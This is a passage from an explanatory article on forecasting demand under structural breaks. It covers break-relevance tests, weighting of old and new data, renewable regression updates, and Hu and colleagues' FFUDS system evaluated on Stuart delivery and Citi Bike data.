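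If only the error variance changes, the optimal weights favor the period with the lower variance. When the variance doubles, each old observation should get twice the weight of a new one. Retraining only on recent data then discards the more informative part of the sample, which explains the post-break window's poor result in the last column of the previous table.

With two breaks, the oldest observations can each deserve more weight than any later one. Pesaran and colleagues give an example that corresponds to 30 observations around 90 parcels, then 30 around 130, then 40 around the current level of 100, all with a standard deviation of 20. Each observation in the first regime gets a weight of 1.4%, compared with 0.5% in the second and 1.1% in the current one. The low values from the first regime offset the high ones from the second.

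Old data are also useful if demand returns to an earlier pattern. In *Calibration window selection based on change-point detection for forecasting electricity prices*, Nasiadka, Nitka and Weron (2022) use a change-point method to find past periods similar to the present and fit autoregressions only to those. Their forecasts of German day-ahead electricity prices were significantly more accurate than those from commonly used approaches. For the university town in the first section, the equivalent would be to retrain the model on last year's term-time data in the first week of the new term.

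### Is the break large enough to matter?

An ordinary break test asks whether anything has changed. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, test instead whether the change is large enough for the post-break forecast to beat the full-sample forecast. For a shifted mean with a known break date, both tests use the statistic

W = (difference between the two means)² / [s²(1/n1 + 1/n2)]

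Boot and Pick test the null hypothesis that the shift is exactly the critical size (ζ = 1), at which the two forecasts are equally accurate, rather than the usual null hypothesis of no shift. The test statistic W tends to be larger under their null, so the 5% critical value is 7.00 instead of 3.84. With 90 old and 10 new observations and a standard deviation of 20 parcels, the estimated shift must exceed 17.6 parcels, rather than 13.1, to reject the null.

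An estimated shift of 15 parcels would therefore be statistically significant without passing the stricter test. The post-break forecast would still be the better guess, because the estimate is more than twice the critical shift of 6.7 parcels. The 5% level limits the risk of wrongly replacing the full-sample forecast. A platform that considers wrongly keeping it just as bad would choose a lower threshold, for the reason Chiu and colleagues gave.

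In a regression, the test depends on the forecast as well as the parameters. If only the Friday effect has changed, the break matters only for Friday forecasts. Likewise, a large change in the temperature coefficient may not matter on a day of average temperature.

Boot and Pick applied their test to 130 monthly US macroeconomic and financial series, with forecasts from 1970 to 2015. They fitted autoregressions to rolling 120-month windows and tested for a break in the intercept. With one lag, a standard test by Andrews found a break in 21.9% of the windows, and the new test found a relevant break in 10.2%. With six lags, the figures were 11.4% and 3.7%. Where at least one test found a break, using the new test instead of Andrews's to choose between the post-break and full-sample forecasts reduced the mean squared error by an average of 5.2% with one lag and 7.1% with six.

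These results may not carry over to delivery demand. A platform collects 120 hourly counts in eight days, and a new business contract can shift an area's demand by far more than a typical change in a monthly price index. Even in the macroeconomic data, the results varied over time. After the financial crisis of 2008–09, the new test briefly found about as many breaks as the standard one. Like the standard tests described earlier, the main test doesn't search for breaks in the last 15% of each window, which is 18 months in this application.

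### When the date is uncertain

All the critical shifts so far assume a known break date. Pesaran and colleagues show how accurate forecasts are when the date has to be estimated. The table gives mean squared errors relative to the full-sample forecast, with 90 observations before the break and ten after it. The first row comes from a formula, and the other rows are averages over 10,000 simulations.

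| Forecast | Shift of 0.5 SD | 1 SD | 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break, known date | 0.907 | 0.604 | 0.259 |
| Post-break, estimated date | 1.030 | 0.747 | 0.262 |
| Optimal weights, estimated date and size | 1.014 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| Average over windows | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.706 |
| Robust weights, any date | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.662 |
| Robust weights, date between 75 and 98 | 0.901 | 0.705 | 0.480 |

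When the break is half a standard deviation, the post-break forecast is 9% better than the full-sample forecast if the break date is known, but 3% worse if the date is uncertain. When the break is two standard deviations, uncertainty about the date makes almost no difference, because a break that large is easy to date.

The robust weights in the last two rows do not require a single break date. Pesaran and colleagues average the optimal weights over all dates in a range, treating each date as equally likely. Each observation's weight is zero before the earliest possible break date, rises through the range and is constant after the latest. Knowing that the break lies in the last quarter of the sample improves the result considerably. The detectors described earlier could supply such a range, for example from the candidate dates in FOCuS or the run-length probabilities in the Bayesian method.

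In *Online appendix to “Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?”* (2019), Boot and Pick calculate the critical shift when the break date is unknown but lies between 5% and 95% of the way through the sample. For a break 90% of the way through, the critical shift is 1.48 times its known-date value, which raises it from 6.7 to about 10 parcels in the example. The 5% critical value for W rises from 7.00 to 13.74. These are large-sample results, so they are only approximate for 100 observations.

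When the date of a small break is uncertain, it is safer to date it too early than too late. Suppose ten observations have arrived since the break. If the forecaster dates the break five observations too late and uses only the last five, the excess squared error doubles from 10% to 20% of s², whatever the size of the shift. If the forecaster dates it five observations too early, the window contains ten new observations and five old ones. The excess squared error is then 9% of s² for a shift of half a standard deviation, 18% for one and 32% for one and a half. Eklund and colleagues take the date of the alarm as the date of the break, which is always too late if the alarm is real.

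### When the alarm may be false

A false alarm adds more forecast error than the first row of the opening table suggests, because the data that trigger an alarm are unusual. Suppose a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises an alarm ten counts after its last zero. For the sum to pass 5, those ten errors must have averaged more than one standard deviation. If nothing has changed, a post-break mean based on them is more than 20 parcels too high, and its excess squared error is at least 100% of s² rather than 10%.

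This is a good reason to combine forecasts even when real breaks are large. Suppose half of all alarms are false in this way and the other half reflect a jump of 30 parcels. With 90 older counts, the average excess squared error is about 55% of s² for the post-break forecast, 93% for the full-sample forecast and 40% for the equal-weight combination. If six in seven alarms are false, as in the earlier calculation for 294 areas at this threshold, the error is 87% for the post-break forecast, 28% for the full-sample forecast and 33% for the combination, so the platform does best to leave the model unchanged. These calculations ignore the smaller selection effect in real breaks.

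Counts from the following days correct the problem because the detector did not select them. A platform that retrains immediately should therefore re-estimate every night for about the first week rather than keep the first post-break estimate.

### Too few observations for the whole model

A forecasting model with effects for 15 hours and seven weekdays, a trend and three past values of demand has about 25 parameters, compared with one for a simple mean. If the predictors behave alike before and after the break, each parameter adds about s²/n2 to the average squared error of the post-break forecast. For a shift in the level alone, the critical shift is therefore five times as large with 25 parameters as with one. With 180 days of history and one week of new data, the critical shift is about half a standard deviation for this model and a tenth for a simple mean.

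After one day, the platform has 15 new counts, too few to estimate 25 parameters. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend at least two to three observations per parameter, which here means 50 to 75 counts, or four to five days, but a model with weekday effects needs a full week.

A short window can also understate risk. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) notes that short estimation windows did not reflect past turbulence during the financial crisis. A platform that sets its reserve of couriers using data from two calm weeks could make the same mistake. The paper recommends using the full sample to select predictors, even when a different window or weighting is better for estimating their coefficients. It concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose that window or weighting.

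One solution is to re-estimate only the level. The platform keeps the hour and weekday effects from the full history, averages the old model's forecast errors since the break, and adds this average to every new forecast. Economists call this an intercept correction. It estimates one parameter instead of 25, so ten counts can be enough.

In *Forecasting retailer product sales in the presence of structural change*, Huang, Fildes and Soopramanien apply this method to weekly sales of 1,831 grocery products in the United States, and also try averaging forecasts from different estimation windows. Their methods forecast more accurately than conventional models that ignore structural change. But averaging includes some forecasts from short, noisy windows, and the intercept correction passes random errors in recent sales on to the forecasts. For example, if the correction averages the errors from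 four weeks, an unexpected promotion that sells 80 extra units in one of them raises every later forecast by 20.

The correction must also match how demand changed. Suppose average demand is 20 parcels at 9am, 180 at 8pm and 100 over the whole day, and it rises by 30% at all hours. Adding 30 to every forecast makes the 9am forecast 24 too high and the 8pm forecast 24 too low. Multiplying every forecast by 1.3 gives the right value at both times and still needs only one new parameter.

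Neither correction is enough if demand has also become more persistent, as in the induced shift that Castle and colleagues describe. But ρ rises only from 0.8 to about 0.846 in that example, and an estimate of ρ from one week of hourly counts has a standard error of about 0.06. The platform would need roughly six weeks of post-break data for the rise to equal two standard errors.

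## How does a complete system detect breakdowns and re-estimate across hundreds of streams?

Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams (FFUDS), a system that Hu and colleagues published in *Information Systems Research* in 2025, combines a demand model, a detector and a rule for re-estimation. They developed it with the company Stuart and tested it by replaying Stuart's data night by night from February 2019 to March 2021. Stuart's own forecasts came from Prophet, a free forecasting package from Facebook.

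FFUDS fits the same equation separately to each of the 294 UK areas, so each area has its own coefficients, loss series and break dates. Adding past demand from neighbouring areas to the equation did not improve accuracy.

### One night's work

After the day's last count, the system takes these steps for each area:

1. Read the day's 15 counts.
2. Update the full-sample model and forecast the next 105 hours.
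3. Update the post-break model and forecast the same hours.
4. Average the two forecasts for each hour, with equal weights.
5. Score last night's forecasts against the day's counts and add the total to the loss series.
6. Search the loss series for a breakdown. If there is one, restart the post-break sample and the loss series from the day after the break.

Until the first break, the two models use the same data, so their average equals the full-sample forecast. The search for breaks runs after the forecasts, so an alarm on Tuesday night first affects Wednesday night's forecasts.

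### The demand regression

For hour t, which falls on weekday w at time of day k, the model is

d(t) = α·t + γ_w + δ_k + Σ φ_{i,k}·d(t−i) + ε(t)

Demand is the sum of a linear trend, a weekday effect, an hour effect, a weighted sum of past counts and a random error. The weighted sum covers lags i from 1 to 105, measured in trading hours. A lag of 1 is the previous trading hour, 15 is the same hour the day before, and 105 is the same hour a week before. The weights φ can differ by time of day.

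Hu and colleagues built two versions. In the expert version, knowledge from the platform determines which lags to keep:

| Hours | Past counts in the model |
|---|---|
| 9am to noon | Same hour last week |
| 1pm to 9pm | Previous hour, same hour yesterday, same hour last week |
| 10pm and 11pm | Previous hour, same hour last week |

Hours in the same row share their coefficients, so there are only six lag coefficients. The trend, 15 hour effects and six weekday effects (the seventh weekday is the baseline) bring the total to 28, excluding the terms for Christmas and New Year.

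The other version starts with all 105 lags and gives each one a separate coefficient for each hour of the day, for a total of 1,575. It then selects lags from the data using the lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. This version suits a company without experts to consult. It was about as accurate as the expert version before the pandemic and about 6% more accurate afterwards.

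The model runs before tomorrow's counts exist, so it has to use its own forecasts in their place. The 1pm forecast uses the noon forecast as its previous hour. Since the morning hours use only last week's counts, every "previous hour" in the expert version's nightly run is a forecast. The week-old count is always known, even for the last of the 105 hours.

These lags determine how fast the model reacts on its own. If demand jumps on Tuesday morning, the forecast for Wednesday afternoon uses Tuesday's counts. The forecast for Wednesday morning still relies on the previous Wednesday's counts, so morning forecasts hardly react until a week has passed.

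### Updating the model without the old data

Luo and Song (2020), in *Renewable estimation and incremental inference in generalized linear models with streaming data sets*, call an estimator renewable if it can be updated from a new batch and a summary of the old data. The simplest example is a mean. If 2,700 counts average 100 and today's 15 counts average 130, the new mean is

(2,700 × 100 + 15 × 130) / 2,715 = 100.17

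The calculation needs the old mean and the number of old counts, but not the counts themselves.

Least-squares regression works the same way. Let X be the table of today's predictors, with 15 rows and 28 columns, and let y hold today's 15 counts. J is the sum of X′X over all earlier days and plays the part of the number of old counts. The new coefficients are

b_new = (J + X′X)⁻¹ (J·b_old + X′y)

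The updated coefficients are identical to those from a regression on the whole history. Least-squares coefficients satisfy J·b_old = X′y summed over the old days, so the second bracket contains that sum for the old and new data together. Hu and colleagues write the last term as X′X times the coefficients fitted to today's batch alone, which equals X′y for that batch. But 15 counts cannot determine 28 coefficients, so calculating X′y directly is easier in practice.

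For each area, the system must store 28 coefficients, the 406 distinct entries of J, and the last 105 counts, which fill in the lags. The detector may date a break several days back, so the system must also keep the counts since that date to restart the post-break sample there.

Storing less data hardly matters for a platform of this size, since the 27 months of counts for all 294 areas come to 3.6 million numbers, or about 29 megabytes. The reduction in computation is larger, because the update processes 15 rows per area instead of as many as 12,315.

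For models other than linear regression, the update is only approximate. Luo and Song replace the old data's contribution with a linear approximation around the last estimate. Their method covers Poisson regression, a natural choice for small counts. The gap between their estimate and the one from fitting all the data at once shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total number of observations. They tested the method with a logistic regression on 23,184 US car crashes, divided into 84 monthly batches. The coefficient for drivers aged 65 or over was 0.876, compared with 0.889 from fitting all the data at once.

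A renewable update reproduces the full-sample estimate, so it adapts to a break very slowly, like the nightly updated mean in the first section. Luo and Song assume that all batches share the same true coefficients and leave streams that violate this assumption to future research.

Cao and Wang (2026) warn in *Renewable Online Expectile Regression for Heterogeneous Streaming Data with Abnormal Batches* that naively adding a batch from a different process can cause bias to accumulate in the estimate. They propose two remedies for expectile regression, a related method that can penalise forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high. The first tests whether each new batch is compatible with the current coefficients and skips it if not. The second gives suspicious batches less weight.

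Both remedies suit a temporary fault, such as a day with a broken data feed. But after a permanent jump in demand, the first would reject day after day of data and keep the old model indefinitely. FFUDS instead keeps the full-sample model running and starts a second one on the new data.

### Finding a breakdown in the losses

The detector's input for each area is a daily series, the sum of the losses on the 15 next-day forecasts. The system searches each series for breaks with PELT, which chooses the set of breaks with the lowest penalised cost. Hu and colleagues use a version that assumes normally distributed losses and looks for changes in their mean and variance.

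A daily sum is simple but doesn't show what time the break occurred. If demand jumps at 5pm on Tuesday, the loss rises for only part of Tuesday, and PELT may place the end of the old regime on either Monday or Tuesday. In either case, the new sample starts at 9am the next day.

The choice of loss affects what the detector can find. If the forecast for 9am is half a parcel, that hour's SMAPE term is 100 when no order comes and 33 when one does, so a single order changes the daily sum by 67. If demand rises from 100 to 130 parcels in each of five dinner hours and the forecast stays at 100, the sum rises by only about 28, assuming a standard deviation of 20 parcels. In areas with quiet mornings, squared errors would prevent a single order from outweighing a sustained rise like this.

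PELT needs at least two days on each side of a break, because variance can't be estimated from a single value. Suppose daily losses averaged 300 over 30 days, with a standard deviation of 30. With a penalty of 3 ln n (for a new mean, a new variance and the date of the break), a lasting rise to 450 typically triggers an alarm after two days. A lasting rise to 360 takes about three or four days.

Such short segments can also cause false alarms. If the next two losses are 299 and 301, nothing has gone wrong, but their variance is so small that giving them their own segment lowers the cost by 11.5. This exceeds the penalty of 10.4, so PELT reports a break. *Identifying Changes in Mean and Variance*, the software function's manual page on R Documentation, contains a similar case. In simulated data with changes after observations 50, 100 and 150, the function also reports a change after 152. As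 with outliers, a longer minimum segment would prevent this.

Restarting the loss series after each break prevents the system from finding the same break again the next night. The new series usually contains at most one break, but if PELT finds several, FFUDS uses the earliest. Suppose that on the night of 20 March, PELT finds breaks after 10 March and 17 March. Starting from the earlier break gives the post-break model ten days of data instead of three, although seven of those days come from the regime between the two breaks. In an experiment with three other detectors, Hu and colleagues found that using the latest break instead raised SMAPE by at most about 0.01%. The choice of detector also mattered little. Of eight alternatives to PELT, six gave SMAPE values within 1% of PELT's, and the other two were 2.7% worse after the pandemic began.

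PELT also reports a break when losses fall, so it could flag an improvement in the forecast. If a simple mean forecast is 30 parcels too low after a jump, with a standard deviation of 20, its squared errors add up to about 19,500 a day. Once the system includes the post-break forecast in the average, the error halves to 15 parcels and the daily loss drops to about 9,400. PELT would probably report this drop as a new break within a week. The system would then discard its post-break sample and return to the full-sample forecast.

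The effect should be weaker in the actual model because its lags correct part of the error before the post-break forecast is available. In Wimbledon, the one area Hu and colleagues describe in detail, FFUDS found nine breaks in 26 months, so it was not restarting constantly. Still, a platform could remove the risk if, when losses fall, it restarted only the loss series and kept the post-break sample.

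### The first week after a break

The post-break model uses counts from up to a week earlier, so Hu and colleagues wait seven days after each detected break before using it. During that week, the full-sample forecast gets all the weight, and only the lags correct for the break.

They tried filling the gap with a lasso regression whose only lag was the previous hour, and with the last-week forecast. Both changed the overall error by less than 1%, which they attribute to the small number of days involved. In Wimbledon, the weeks after nine breaks would account for 63 of about 790 days, or 8%. Even a method that cut the error by a tenth on those days would improve the overall average by about 0.8%. The experiment therefore does not rule out a worthwhile gain in the week after a break.

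From the eighth day, the two forecasts have equal weights, although the post-break sample still contains most weekdays only once. If the first Saturday after the break was rainy and brought 20 extra orders an hour, the post-break model would include most of that excess in its Saturday effect. Averaging with the full-sample forecast roughly halves the resulting error the following Saturday.

In all areas, the weights then stay equal until the next break, although the previous section showed that the best weight on the full sample falls as new data arrive. Hu and colleagues keep the weights fixed because estimated weights often perform poorly in practice, but suggest a data-driven rule as a possible improvement.

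### Computing time

Hu and colleagues timed one nightly run on a 16-core workstation. The run included estimation and a week of hourly forecasts for all UK areas. They compared FFUDS with Prophet, automatic exponential smoothing (ETS), a seasonal model of past values and past errors (SARIMA), and a neural network with a memory of earlier inputs (LSTM). The short history ends in early 2019 and the long one in 2021. The last column scales the long-history times to 10,000 areas, assuming that run time is proportional to the number of areas.

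| Method | Short history | Long history | Long history, 10,000 areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFUDS, expert version | 3 seconds | 26 seconds | 15 minutes |
| FFUDS, lasso version | 15 seconds | 247 seconds | 2.3 hours |
| ETS | 137 seconds | 1,681 seconds | 16 hours |
| SARIMA | 22 minutes | 81 minutes | 46 hours |
| Prophet | 6 minutes | 99 minutes | 56 hours |
| LSTM | 4.5 hours | 201 hours | 285 days |

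For nightly planning in the UK alone, every method except LSTM is fast enough. A platform that closes at midnight and reopens at 9am has nine hours, and even Prophet needs less than two. Training the LSTM network every night would take at least 23 such workstations running in parallel. In the accuracy tests, Hu and colleagues retrained it only once a month.

Speed matters more if the platform wants to update its forecasts during the day. Both versions of FFUDS could run every 15 minutes. ETS takes 28 minutes, so it could run once an hour, while SARIMA and Prophet are too slow to run even hourly on one machine. Speed also matters for a company with thousands of areas, and the expert version would still finish in minutes at that scale.

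Computing cost is a weaker argument. At the cloud prices Hu and colleagues used, a year of nightly runs with the long history costs about $1 for the expert version, $11 for the lasso version, $73 for ETS and $257 for Prophet. Only LSTM is expensive, at $31,470.

The expert version took nine times as long with the long history as with the short one. A renewable update should take about the same time every night, however long the history is, so the timed program probably included other work that grows with the data. Without that work, the program might be even faster.

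### Adding the detector to other models

The detector needs only forecasts and actual demand, so it works with any forecasting method. For the rest of the scheme, a platform fits its model once to the full history and once to the post-break sample, then averages the two forecasts. Hu and colleagues did this with ETS, SARIMA and LSTM, and all three became more accurate with negligible extra computing time.

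The scheme cannot help the last-week forecast, which has no parameters to re-estimate. Prophet already has a change-point method, which detects changes in the growth rate of its trend rather than in forecast losses. Users can tune how readily the trend changes.

How long to wait after a break before re-estimating depends on the model. The LSTM network has ten units and, if it reads one count at a time, about 490 parameters, while the expert regression has 28 coefficients. A week of post-break data provides only 105 counts, so the network may need a longer wait than the regression.

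Hu and colleagues also used FFUDS to forecast hourly departures in 16 areas of Citi Bike, New York's bike-share scheme. The bikes are available around the clock, so a week has 168 hourly counts and the model includes 168 lags. They had no expert knowledge of the scheme, so they used only the lasso version. They also added month-of-year effects, which cannot be estimated from a short post-break sample. If a break occurs in early May, the post-break model has no June data when June begins, so the seasonal change has to come from the full-sample forecast.

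Hu and colleagues' later London system monitors a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The system compares new losses with a reference batch, which it replaces after every detected shift. It alerts an engineer rather than averaging two forecasts, and the engineer can decide whether to retrain the model.

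## Did break detection beat unadjusted forecasts before and after the pandemic began?

Hu and colleagues tested forecasting models on Stuart's deliveries and New York's shared bikes. Every model they ran both with and without break detection made smaller errors with it, both before the pandemic and after it began. Most of the gains were modest. For Stuart, detection lowered the SMAPE of two standard statistical models by 2% to 4%, and that of a neural network by 4% before the pandemic and 12% after it began. The study also reports much larger gains, including a saving of about £3 million a year, but these come from comparing FFUDS with other models, so the benefit of detecting breaks can't be separated from the benefit of a better model.

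### The Stuart test

The data are hourly parcel counts for 294 UK areas from 1 January 2019 to 31 March 2021. The first estimates used data from January 2019, and nightly forecasts began in February. Demand grew gradually in early 2019 and then levelled off until March 2020. The first lockdown cut demand sharply for several weeks, after which it grew faster than it had before until the data end. Most areas open both before and after spring 2020 finished with several times their earlier demand.

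To see how unstable the streams were, Hu and colleagues ran a version of PELT retrospectively over each area's complete series of counts, separately from the nightly search for breakdowns in the forecast losses. It found about eleven breaks per area, or one every ten or eleven weeks, though a few areas had hardly any and one had 22. Only 181 of the roughly 3,200 breaks, about 6%, fell on 22 or 23 March 2020, as the first lockdown began, and at least 113 areas had no break on those two days.

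Hu and colleagues split their results into a "pre-Covid" period, from February 2019 to March 2020, and a "post-Covid" period, from April 2020 to March 2021, when the pandemic was still going on. Breaks were more frequent in the second period, and 35% of the time they affected several areas at once.

This split puts the first days of the lockdown in the "pre-Covid" period. FFUDS waits a week after a break before using its post-break model, so after a break on 23 March it would have switched to that model around 1 April, just as the second period starts. The second period therefore excludes the days when demand collapsed and FFUDS could do little to improve the forecasts. Those days make up only 2% of the first period and hardly affect its average, so neither average shows how well FFUDS performed during the collapse.

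### FFUDS against other models

The table gives each method's SMAPE for next-day forecasts as a percentage of the SMAPE of FFUDS's expert version. The last column is an estimate of how much more each method would cost Stuart per year than the expert version.

| Method | Before April 2020 | From April 2020 | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFUDS, expert version | 100 | 100 | – |
| FFUDS, lasso version | 100.1 | 94.2 | −£501,000 |
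| Last-week forecast | 125.2 | 120.3 | £1,604,000 |
| Prophet | 103.7 | 115.5 | £3,071,000 |
| LSTM | 111.4 | 121.1 | £1,584,000 |
| LSTM with detection | 106.7 | 106.2 | £18,000 |
| SARIMA | 115.0 | 104.9 | £1,334,000 |
| SARIMA with detection | 110.9 | 101.5 | £784,000 |
| ETS | 106.8 | 101.6 | £623,000 |
| ETS with detection | 104.8 | 99.0 | £156,000 |

A score of 120 means that the FFUDS error was 17% lower, although Hu and colleagues describe this as performing 20% better. Their March 2023 draft compared FFUDS only with the last-week forecast, Prophet and LSTM, whose errors were all at least 15% higher than those of FFUDS after the pandemic began. The published version added SARIMA and ETS, which used no break detection and had errors only 4.9% and 1.6% higher than those of FFUDS in the same period.

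FFUDS's lead over Prophet grew from less than 4% before the pandemic began to more than 15% afterward. Breaks had become more frequent, but a test in the online appendix suggests that break detection gave FFUDS no clear advantage over Prophet unless the regression also included recent demand counts. When Hu and colleagues removed those counts and kept only the trend, weekday and hour effects, FFUDS scored 104.8 before the onset and 114.4 after it. These scores are almost the same as those of Prophet, which doesn't use past demand as a predictor either.

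The opposite test kept past demand and dropped the trend, weekday and hour effects. The score was 102.1 before the pandemic began and 97.7 afterward, so the expert version forecast slightly better without these effects in the pandemic year. This may be because the estimated effects change slowly, while last week's count for the same hour already reflects the latest daily pattern.

SMAPE mostly fell after the pandemic began. For the hours that were hardest to forecast, it dropped from about 80% to 45%, partly because many areas had had almost no morning orders before the pandemic, which inflated their SMAPE. Demand also became more regular. A model with only a trend and effects for hour and weekday explained about 80% of the variation during the first lockdown and close to 95% by early 2021. Errors measured in parcels generally grew because there were many more parcels to forecast. Larger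 areas had lower SMAPE, but this advantage levelled off above a certain size. The hardest areas to forecast were small ones with little growth.

### The same model with and without detection

Isolating the effect of detection requires running the same model with and without it. Hu and colleagues did this for LSTM, SARIMA and ETS, comparing an unadjusted version that uses the full history with one that adds the FFUDS scheme. The table gives the resulting reductions in three measures of error, calculated from the published scores.

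| Model | SMAPE, before | SMAPE, after | RMSE, before | RMSE, after | Cost, before | Cost, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.2% | 12.3% | 8.4% | 13.8% | 7.9% | 17.7% |
| SARIMA | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| ETS | 1.8% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 5.6% |

Detection helped in all 18 comparisons. These are relative reductions, so a 3.3% gain would lower a SMAPE of 30 to 29.

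The neural network gained the most from break detection, probably because monthly retraining made it the slowest to adapt on its own. SARIMA and ETS were re-estimated every night, and both can give recent observations more weight than old ones, so a detector had less to correct.

Breaks were more frequent after the pandemic began, but this did not always make detection more valuable. Its effect on SMAPE tripled for LSTM, rose slightly for ETS and stayed about the same for SARIMA. Its effect on cost rose for all three models. Demand was growing for most of the second period, so forecasts that relied on old data tended to be too low, and a missing parcel costs Stuart about twice as much as a surplus one. That would explain why detection reduced costs by more than it reduced RMSE.

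The choice of model could matter more than detection. After the pandemic began, ETS without detection had a SMAPE about 4% lower than LSTM with detection. Under the cost function, LSTM with detection did better, coming within 2% of FFUDS, while ETS without detection was 9% worse. Whether a platform should install a detector or replace its model therefore depends on which errors matter to it.

### Bike demand in New York

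Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison in the 16 Citi Bike areas using data from January 2019 to May 2023. The table gives the SMAPE of next-day forecasts relative to FFUDS and the reduction from adding detection.

| Model | Before, without | Before, with | Reduction | After, without | After, with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 108.3 | 100.3 | 7.4% | 111.0 | 104.2 | 6.1% |
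| SARIMA | 109.4 | 105.5 | 3.5% | 113.3 | 106.0 | 6.4% |
| ETS | 123.1 | 111.0 | 9.9% | 152.1 | 125.1 | 17.8% |

ETS gained the least from detection at Stuart but the most here. LSTM gained slightly less after the pandemic began than before. The benefit of detection therefore depends on how well the model fits the stream, so a platform can't predict it from the method alone.

A large gain can also mean that the unadjusted model was poor. The last-week forecast scored 104.7 before the onset and 109.9 after it. In both periods it beat all the standard models run without detection, including Prophet, which scored 146.9 and 177.8. Even with detection, ETS was 14% worse than the last-week forecast after the onset.

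FFUDS found about 28 breaks per area, 83% of them after the pandemic began, partly because that period is much longer. If it starts in April 2020, as in the Stuart test, it covers 38 of the 52 months of forecasts, and the rate rose from about one break every three months to somewhat less than two. Some of these alarms may also reflect the seasons, because cycling drops every winter and a model with little more than a year of history has data on only one such drop.

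### Detectors, weights and one London area

The choice of detector made little difference at Stuart. With SMAPE scaled so that PELT scored 100, the eight alternatives Hu and colleagues tried scored between 99.4 and 102.7. The Bayesian method of Adams and MacKay scored 100.4 before the pandemic began and 99.7 after. A method that can find at most one change in a series matched PELT in both periods. Because the loss series restarts after every alarm, that method can still find later changes.

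The two weakest alternatives have identical scores in both periods, 100.75 and 102.66. They come from the same software package but use different statistics. They may have found the same breaks, or the table may repeat one method's results by mistake.

If such different detectors lead to equally accurate forecasts, the exact timing of an alarm cannot matter much. The detectors may all find the large breaks that cause the biggest forecast errors. Or the rest of the system may limit the effect of any one alarm, because half the weight stays on the full-sample forecast and recent counts enter the regression anyway. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the nine methods would be interchangeable in a system that relied entirely on the post-break forecast.

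The weights in the forecast combination mattered somewhat more. Hu and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the full-sample forecast. Accuracy improved with more weight on the full sample before the pandemic and with more weight on the post-break sample after it began. Equal weights were not the best in either period, but they gave the most stable results across the two. That stability is a reasonable argument for equal weights, since nobody could have known in February 2019 which weights would suit the following two years.

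The weights experiment also tests whether break detection helps FFUDS's own regression, because a weight of 1 means ignoring the breaks. Extra weight on the full sample helped before the pandemic, so detection probably helped the regression little or not at all in that period, although it did help LSTM, SARIMA and ETS. Detection did help the regression after the pandemic began. The appendix shows these results only in a chart whose scale runs from 98 to 104, with FFUDS at 100, so the weights changed SMAPE by a few percent at most.

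In Wimbledon, which Hu and colleagues consider representative, most of the nine detected breaks coincide with a clear change in the daily loss, especially towards the end. SMAPE was between 20% and 60% before the pandemic and between 10% and 30% near the end of the data, so at least some of the later breaks probably marked an improvement in the forecasts. FFUDS was more accurate than Prophet for long stretches, particularly from July 2020, but Prophet did better on some days. Accuracy varied little by day of the week, though it was slightly worse on Fridays.

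### The value of better forecasts

Hu and colleagues estimate that Prophet's errors would cost Stuart £3.07 million a year more than those of FFUDS. They added up the losses across all areas from January to March 2021 under Stuart's cost function and scaled the total to a full year. The difference is about £29 per area per day.

That quarter was unusual because demand was at its highest and England spent most of it in its third national lockdown, with restaurants closed to diners. It also seems to have been particularly bad for Prophet. Over the whole pandemic year, Prophet's errors cost 31% more than those of FFUDS, and the last-week forecast's errors cost 27% more. In the annualised figures, however, Prophet's extra cost is almost twice that of the last-week forecast. If the gap had been as narrow in early 2021 as over the whole year, Prophet's annualised extra cost would have been about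 £1.8 million.

The comparison with Prophet also says little about detection, for the reasons already given. A better estimate comes from subtracting each model's extra cost with detection from its extra cost without it:

| Model | Value of detection per year | Per area per day |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | £1,566,000 | £14.60 |
| SARIMA | £550,000 | £5.10 |
| ETS | £467,000 | £4.40 |

These sums are still large compared with the computing costs, but they depend on the same unusual quarter. Hu and colleagues simulated the savings by replaying past data, and Stuart did not use these forecasts to plan its fleet. The cost function assumes that planners book exactly as many couriers as the forecast implies. A planner who already adds a few couriers on Friday evenings would save less.

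None of the models was designed to minimize cost, which would require a forecast somewhat above the mean. If a forecast of the mean is unbiased and its errors are normally distributed, raising it to the cheapest level lowers the expected cost by about 10%, whatever the size of the errors. Detection lowered the cost of SARIMA and ETS by less than 6%. A company could raise its forecasts without a detector, and the two gains would probably overlap, since raising a forecast also helps when it is too low after a break.

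### Problems with the comparison

Most of the rival methods ran with default or lightly tuned settings. Hu and colleagues used standard software functions for SARIMA and ETS, which select the form of the model automatically but can fit only one seasonal cycle. The ETS function also ignores any cycle longer than 24 observations, so unlike FFUDS it can't represent a week of 105 hourly counts. ETS performed impressively at Stuart despite this limitation, which may explain why it did so badly in New York, where commuters make weekdays very different from weekends.

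Hu and colleagues chose the network's settings after trials in a few areas and then left them unchanged. For Prophet, they tried three values for how readily its trend can change, and the default did best. Another default, which they don't report changing, may have hurt Prophet's forecasts more. It allows changes in trend only in the first 80% of the history. With this default and data from January 2019, Prophet could not have placed a change on the day of the lockdown until mid-July 2020, and at the end of March 2021 it still could not have placed one after mid-October 2020.

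The study also does not compare break detection with a simple model that discards old data without looking for breaks. For example, a platform could refit the FFUDS regression every night to the latest eight weeks. With a break every ten or eleven weeks, that window would often lie mostly within one regime. Hu and colleagues did fit a simpler regression to moving 30-day windows, but they used it only to describe the data, not to forecast.

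Without that rival, even comparing the same model with and without detection doesn't fully isolate the effect of detection. The version with detection also averages two forecasts, and averaging reduces random error on its own. If two forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.9, their average has an RMSE 2.5% lower than either. With a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is 5%. The RMSE gains of SARIMA and ETS were between 3% and 4%. Averaging alone could produce gains of this size, although a model fitted to a short sample usually has larger errors, which would make the gain from averaging smaller.

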